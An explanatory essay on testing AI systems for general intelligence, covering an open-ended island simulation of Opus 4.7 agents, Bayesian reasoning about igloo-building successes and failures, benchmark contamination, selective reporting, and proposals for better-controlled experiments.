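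Eko read a list of every object's position, size, shape and colour, with no pictures, and acted through six written commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. A program told it to begin, and to continue whenever it stopped, but nobody gave it a task. The instructions described Eko as curious and easily bored, so its curiosity came partly from them. Every hour, the island reset and the model's working memory was cleared, but Eko kept the notes it had written in its files.

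Thirteen copies of the AI each spent 30 hours on the island. They stacked cubes into towers, climbed the platforms and laid out pictures on the ground. One spelled its name in 31 cubes. It accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart as a memorial. After the ring came back, the copy set it on a ledge as a basketball hoop. It also bowled the rock at ten cubes. Another copy made a new drawing every hour for 25 hours, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat to go with the anchor. Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026) describes a temple with an obelisk and an altar, and a replica of Stonehenge.

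Some of this was improvised tool use. To reach the Spire, one agent carried the rock to a nearby summit and jumped off the rock, but fell short. It stacked two cubes on the rock, one at a time, and the next jump succeeded. The researchers had also hidden a use for the rock for the agents to find, which was that it produced extra cubes when thrown hard enough. Almost all the agents discovered this.

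### The throw that nobody had planned

The researchers had not planned for one other discovery. A block that an agent threw in the middle of a jump went much higher than one it threw from the ground, because the simulation added the jumper's speed to the block's. Without air resistance, a block thrown straight up at speed v rises by

h = v² ÷ 2g

where g is the strength of gravity. Height depends on the square of the speed, so a jump that adds a fifth to the block's speed makes it rise 44% further. Cloos and colleagues did not know that their simulator allowed this. They report that six agents discovered it, though seven mention the technique in their notes.

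One agent noticed that a throw had gone unusually far and guessed that the block had picked up some of the agent's own speed. If so, a block thrown while the agent was falling should travel less far. The agent tested this and was right. This is better evidence of understanding than the long throw alone, because an agent that had only found a lucky trick would have had no reason to expect a shorter throw.

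The same agents also sometimes drew false conclusions. One decided that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the island has no aerodynamics. Another wrote in its notes that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them to build towers, and it then built some of the worst towers in the group.

The researchers tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving them four one-hour tasks and comparing their results with those of 13 new copies that had never seen the island.

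| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New copies |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

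The model had not changed, so any advantage had to come from the notes. The researchers confirmed this by deleting parts of them. When they removed every mention of the jumping throw from one agent's notes, its time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. Another agent built taller towers after they removed the false belief about placing blocks from its notes.

These experiments show convincingly that the agents learned useful things that nobody had taught them, but are less clear about the role of play. Cloos told Czech Television's ČT24, in *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, that the later gains are causal evidence of a deeper resemblance to play in people and animals. But the study has no comparison group that spent 30 hours on assigned exercises, so the gains might come from any long experience of the island. UNN's *AI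 agents were left alone without any tasks* reports that Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence about the thinking behind the behaviour. She thinks the agents may be playing, but that the paper doesn't establish it.

How much Eko already knew matters more to the question of general intelligence than whether it was playing. Opus 4.7 had presumably read a great deal about physics, sport and video games, and the idea that a moving thrower adds speed to a throw appears in any introduction to mechanics. The agents still had to notice that it applied on the island. A builder who realizes that a way of quarrying stone could also work on snow has done something similar.

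### Failing the test or never taking it

A language model with no robot attached can't build an igloo, and some people count this as a failure. If general intelligence means coping with a wide range of problems, then physical problems are a large part of that range, and the reason a system can't help makes no difference to someone who needs shelter by nightfall. They can also point out that many of the errors in MACGYVER and CreativityBench have nothing to do with lacking a body. For example, a model that suggests stapling tape to a pair of glasses has misunderstood what a stapler can do.

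Others say that the model has never been given the test. St. Amant and Wood made this point about a small child who can't drive a railway spike with a sledgehammer. Eko gives the argument some support, because a model that previously had no body could climb and throw as soon as researchers connected it to one. But the island made this much easier by supplying exact coordinates and letting the model pick up a block with a single command. A model building with snow wouldn't be given a list of the snow's properties.

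Tian and colleagues add that the people in their study also had to solve the problems in their heads, with no objects in front of them. This only partly answers the complaint that a written test is unfair to models, because the people had handled foil, irons and kettles for decades, whereas the models had only read about them. That difference might explain a model's mistakes, but it wouldn't excuse them.

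The two sides are partly arguing about different abilities, making a plan and carrying it out. A chatbot has not failed at carrying out a plan if it never had the means, but it can fail at planning, and researchers can test that without giving it a body. They could have one group of novices follow the chatbot's instructions exactly while another follows Stefansson's page, both using the same kind of drill. If the first group's domes fell down more often, the cause would be the chatbot's plan, not its lack of hands.

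A robot that fails needs a different check, because the fault could lie in its gripper, its cameras or the model controlling it. The researchers could have a skilled igloo builder operate the same robot by remote control, seeing only what its cameras see. If the builder got a dome to stand, the hardware would be good enough for the job, and the failure could be attributed to the model. If the builder also failed, the model's failure would show little about its ability.

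## How much one success or failure should change a belief

Suppose the robot passes every check and the igloo is plainly its own work. People could still disagree about how far one igloo should change anyone's mind about whether the robot is generally intelligent. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, separates what someone believed beforehand from how telling the new evidence is:

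odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the robot's chance of success if it is generally intelligent, divided by its chance of success if it isn't.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is generally intelligent. The observer also expects that a general system would build the igloo 90% of the time, and that a narrow one would do so 60% of the time because guides to igloo building are easy to find. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so a success changes the odds from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, which raises the probability from 10% to only about 14%.

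Now suppose the examiner has made sure the task is new to the system, and the observer thinks a narrow system would succeed 5% of the time. The ratio becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, the odds become 18 to 9, and belief rises to about 67%, even though the igloo may be identical to the one in the earlier case.

After a failure, the observer compares the chances of failing instead. In the first case these are 10% and 40%, a ratio of 0.25, which lowers the belief to 2.7%.

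| Chance of success if general | Chance of success if narrow | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |

The last row is for a task that even a general system might well fail, as many adults fail Duncker's candle problem. Failing such a task should lower the belief that the system is general by much less. A chatbot with no robot attached is bound to fail whether or not it is general, so its failure has a ratio of 1 and should leave the belief at 10%.

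The rule also excludes the popular position that failures count against a system but successes on the same test earn it no credit. The beliefs an observer might hold after the test, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the belief held before it. In the first row, the observer expects a success 63% of the time, which would raise the belief to 14.3%, while a failure would lower it to 2.7%. The weighted average is 63% of 14.3% plus 37% of 2.7%, or 10%, which is the starting belief. The credit for a success can still be very small if the test is easy.

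Two people can agree about all of this and still reach very different conclusions if they start with different beliefs. The success that took the first observer to 67% would take someone who began at 50% to 95%. People may also define general intelligence differently. Someone who requires breadth will count many excellent builders as narrow systems, and so may think 5% is too low.

### The attempts nobody sees

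The 67% figure assumes that the system had one attempt. A system with a 5% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 20 attempts with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If a developer films 20 attempts and publishes only the best, a narrow system will produce an igloo worth showing about two times in three. A general system almost certainly will too, so the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 1.6, and the observer's belief that the system is general should rise to 15%. If the developer then admits that the other 19 igloos collapsed, that belief should fall almost to zero, because a system that succeeds 90% of the time would hardly ever fail 19 times in 20.

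A shared success can mislead readers even if nobody intends it to. If twenty people each give a chatbot one odd problem, only the person who gets a brilliant answer might post it. A reader of GPT-4's egg-stacking answer would similarly want to know how many other puzzles the model had tried.

Selection can also make a system look worse. A system that succeeds 95% of the time has the same 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts, and a critic can post that failure. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes how the statistician Colin Fraser searches for such failures by "torturing" models with slight changes to familiar problems. This is a good way to find where a model fails, but a collection of its worst answers doesn't show how often that happens.

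### When the answer is in the training data

Contamination makes a success weaker evidence of general intelligence because a narrow system is more likely to succeed too. Researchers can check for it by changing a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) paired 30 riddles from the internet with altered versions. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no trick. Nine language models answered both versions of each riddle ten times, and a hundred people answered six items each.

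The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones, so the altered riddles weren't simply harder. In about 90% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models that had memorized more riddles did better on the genuine ones, but a model that had memorized a particular riddle was more likely to get the altered version wrong.

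This is strong evidence that memory inflated the scores on the genuine riddles. It is weaker evidence of a lasting limit, because the researchers ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, and even then Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for tricks on most of the altered riddles. *PHANTOM RECALL*, which used 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, reports that prompting models to reason in a structured way reliably helped but didn't close the gap.

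The igloo problem could be changed to offer a saw as well as a drill. A builder who understood the job would use the saw, but a system that had only learned that puzzles about odd tools have ingenious answers might still use the drill.

Models also score lower on altered programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares two models' scores on 89 tasks from a programming benchmark with their scores on versions that had changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models kept most of their performance, and part of the drop may have come from the new versions being harder. No people tried them for comparison, so this can't be ruled out.

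The same paper has more direct evidence about base models, which are language models before developers train them to follow instructions. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a problem from HumanEval, a well-known programming test, and then kept writing. It produced the next four problems in order, with the official solutions and the original's misspelling of "example", which chance can't plausibly explain. Across many such runs, the model reproduced 96% of the test.

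Counting every reproduced problem as wrong cut one model's average on 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of four. This rule is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those problems without seeing them first. Two of the other models lost less than two points, so contamination varies widely between developers.

Exact copies of test material are the easiest form of contamination to find. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions can also point a model towards the answer. For the igloo, that might include a forum thread about cutting ice with a drill. But if contamination covered all related knowledge, it would also apply to anyone who had watched quarry workers, and the concept would be useless. It seems more useful to ask whether the system had encountered drills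 and snow together before, or only separately.

### From one ability to the next

A person who can build an igloo with a drill can almost certainly hang a picture with one. People make this kind of inference about each other all the time, and it usually works. *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that a machine's success at one sophisticated task, by contrast, is not a sign of general competence.

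Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, tested whether people make the inference about AI anyway. They began with 414 questions from international school mathematics tests. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but its chance of getting a question right was unrelated to how hard people found it.

Other participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. They reasoned about both in much the same way, expecting more errors on questions that people find hard and lowering their expectations most after seeing a failure on an easy question. Their predictions accounted for 39% of the variation in human performance and 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's.

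Building an igloo with a drill impresses people because it seems hard. If what is hard for humans is a poor guide to what is hard for an AI system, the observer has no good way to estimate how often a narrow system would succeed. That estimate made the difference between a belief of 14% and one of 67%.

The lack of any pattern in the ChatGPT of 2024 may not hold for current models, which are far more capable. But models' abilities have remained jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users who get a correct answer to one prompt and a confident, wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, even as scores on software tasks rise sharply. According to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), the pattern is easy to observe but hard to explain,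 because researchers rarely know what a large system computes to reach its answer.

The strong general factor that Krakauer found in benchmark scores is consistent with this, because he compared many models on whole benchmarks, while Dreyfuss and Raux compared questions within one model. A model can do better than other models at nearly everything and still fail on questions that nobody would expect it to miss.

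Misjudging where a model will succeed or fail can make a better model worse to use. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. One can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees it handle the advanced problems may trust it with all mathematics, and will then get more wrong answers than a user who gives the weaker model only arithmetic. The researchers also collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people generalize from one answer to another, and found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

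### What a failure can hide

People can also read too much into failures. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

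Infants stare longer at objects that seem to float, so they apparently expect objects to fall, and drop their toys because they can't control their hands well. Psychologists learned this by using a test that didn't require good motor control. Firestone recommends designing tests for machines that likewise don't require abilities they lack.

Some image-recognition programs confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The mistake looked bizarre, but the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When researchers made people choose from such a list, the people tended to pick the same labels.

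The distinction could be used to excuse every failure, so Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it much more likely that he lacked the ability itself. Firestone draws a similar conclusion about nine image-recognition networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial.

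Performance can overstate or understate ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from anxiety, and criticizes researchers for applying this distinction to language models almost entirely to explain away successes. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition that covers both students, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under suitable conditions when it "tries", and not by coincidence. A single igloo, whether it stands or collapses, can't settle whether a model would succeed reliably.

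A pattern of failures should change a belief more than a single failure does. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lagged behind people in any one of the ten faculties they list would clearly lack the generality of human intelligence. Failing every task that involves planning would therefore be much stronger evidence against a robot's general intelligence than building one bad dome.

### Mitchell's case for better experiments

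Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI researchers should borrow their methods from people who study babies and animals. She sets out six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her December 2025 lecture: researchers should watch for their own habit of seeing human qualities in machines, run control experiments, vary test items, investigate how a system gets its answers, separate performance from competence, and study errors and negative results.

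Her example of a control experiment is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. An official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine, and he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been reading tiny changes in people's expressions. More demonstrations with an informed, visible questioner would not have exposed this.

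Mitchell's own group asked three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to solve puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of Chollet's puzzles. The models had to produce the missing grid and state the rule. When they got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one case, o3 gave a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to produce the correct grid. Similarly, an igloo builder might get the lean of the wall right only because the ground sloped.

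But the models did worse when they worked from pictures instead of lists of numbers, and with pictures they sometimes stated the correct rule but couldn't draw the grid. Scores alone therefore underrated their reasoning on the picture version of the test and overrated it on the number version.

Mitchell repeated the argument in 2026. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview published in August, reports her view that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. In March, she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that people's generality comes more from their social surroundings than from their individual intelligence. She also said that language models did not yet have the world models or the ability to draw analogies needed to deal with novelty.

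That last claim looks less secure since GPT-6 Astra did so well on ARC-AGI-3. Researchers could still apply her method to that result by asking Astra to state the rules of each game, then changing the games in ways that would defeat a shortcut.

### Do critics keep raising the standard?

Many enthusiasts complain that critics choose a harder test whenever a machine passes the old one. Mitchell predicted in *Science* that the Turing Test would "become yet another casualty of our shifting conceptions of intelligence" (quoted in *What I Read*, 2024, a reading log). GPT-4.5 passed such a test seven months later, and people continued to argue about general intelligence much as before.

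The complaint is fair when critics ask more of machines than of people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", or judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. Sakiagak learned to build igloos from his father, so a critic who gives him credit should not deny it to a robot because it had read about igloos.

The usual reply is that a test may turn out not to measure what people thought it did, which psychologists call a lack of construct validity. Before Deep Blue, a reasonable person could have believed that only a general intelligence would play chess at the highest level, but Deep Blue showed that a narrow system could. In the worked example, this is like learning that a narrow system had a 60% chance of building the igloo, not 5%. Belief should then drop from 67% to 14%, even though the system did build the igloo.

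Deciding after a success that the test was a poor measure of intelligence requires evidence beyond the success itself. For example, Deep Blue was useless at other games, and wild crows were found to bend sticks, which made Betty's hook less surprising. A critic who rejects a test only because a machine has passed it is assuming the conclusion.

AI companies also retire tests that are no longer informative. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing a programming benchmark that the company had used to track progress, because of growing contamination. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues more generally that scores become less informative as more models approach the maximum and more of the questions leak. Replacing an old test is often justified, but critics would be more convincing if they said before seeing the results what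 they would accept as evidence.

### A better igloo test

An examiner could improve on the single igloo in six ways.

1. Use unseen combinations of tool and goal. Twelve tools and twelve goals give 144 pairs, such as a drill and a snow shelter or a shovel and a footbridge. The examiner removes pairs that are impossible or that already have published solutions, keeps the rest private, and draws ten at random so that nobody can pick the ones that suit the system.
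2. Give each task a matched variant that looks almost the same but needs a different response. In one variant a saw lies next to the drill, and in another the snow is too soft to cut into blocks, so the right response is to say so.
3. Fix the number of attempts beforehand and report every one, including those that the developer stopped early.
4. Give people the same tasks, with the same tools, instructions and practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people in such studies sometimes get practice trials when the models get none. *H-ARC* (2024) adds that average human scores can depend on pay, time pressure and who takes part, so the examiner should report all three. People also tire, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, and need shorter sessions.
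5. Check the result physically or in a simulation. An igloo might have to stand overnight and then bear a person's weight. Before relying on a simulation, the examiner should confirm that it correctly predicts which real domes fall down.
6. State in advance what each result would mean. Enthusiasts and critics write down how often they expect a general system and a narrow one to succeed, and the examiner publishes their figures before the first attempt.

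Suppose both sides agree that a general system would solve each of the ten tasks 70% of the time and a narrow one 30% of the time. Each success then multiplies the odds that the system is general by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. Seven successes and three failures give a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, which would raise a 10% belief to 77%. That is more than the 67% from one igloo that a narrow system could hardly ever build, even though each of the ten tasks is much weaker evidence on its own. Five successes would leave the belief at 10%, and three would lower it to about 0.4%.

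This calculation assumes that the ten results are independent. If drilling a row of holes solved seven of the tasks, those seven successes would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. The examiner should therefore check that the pairs need different solutions.
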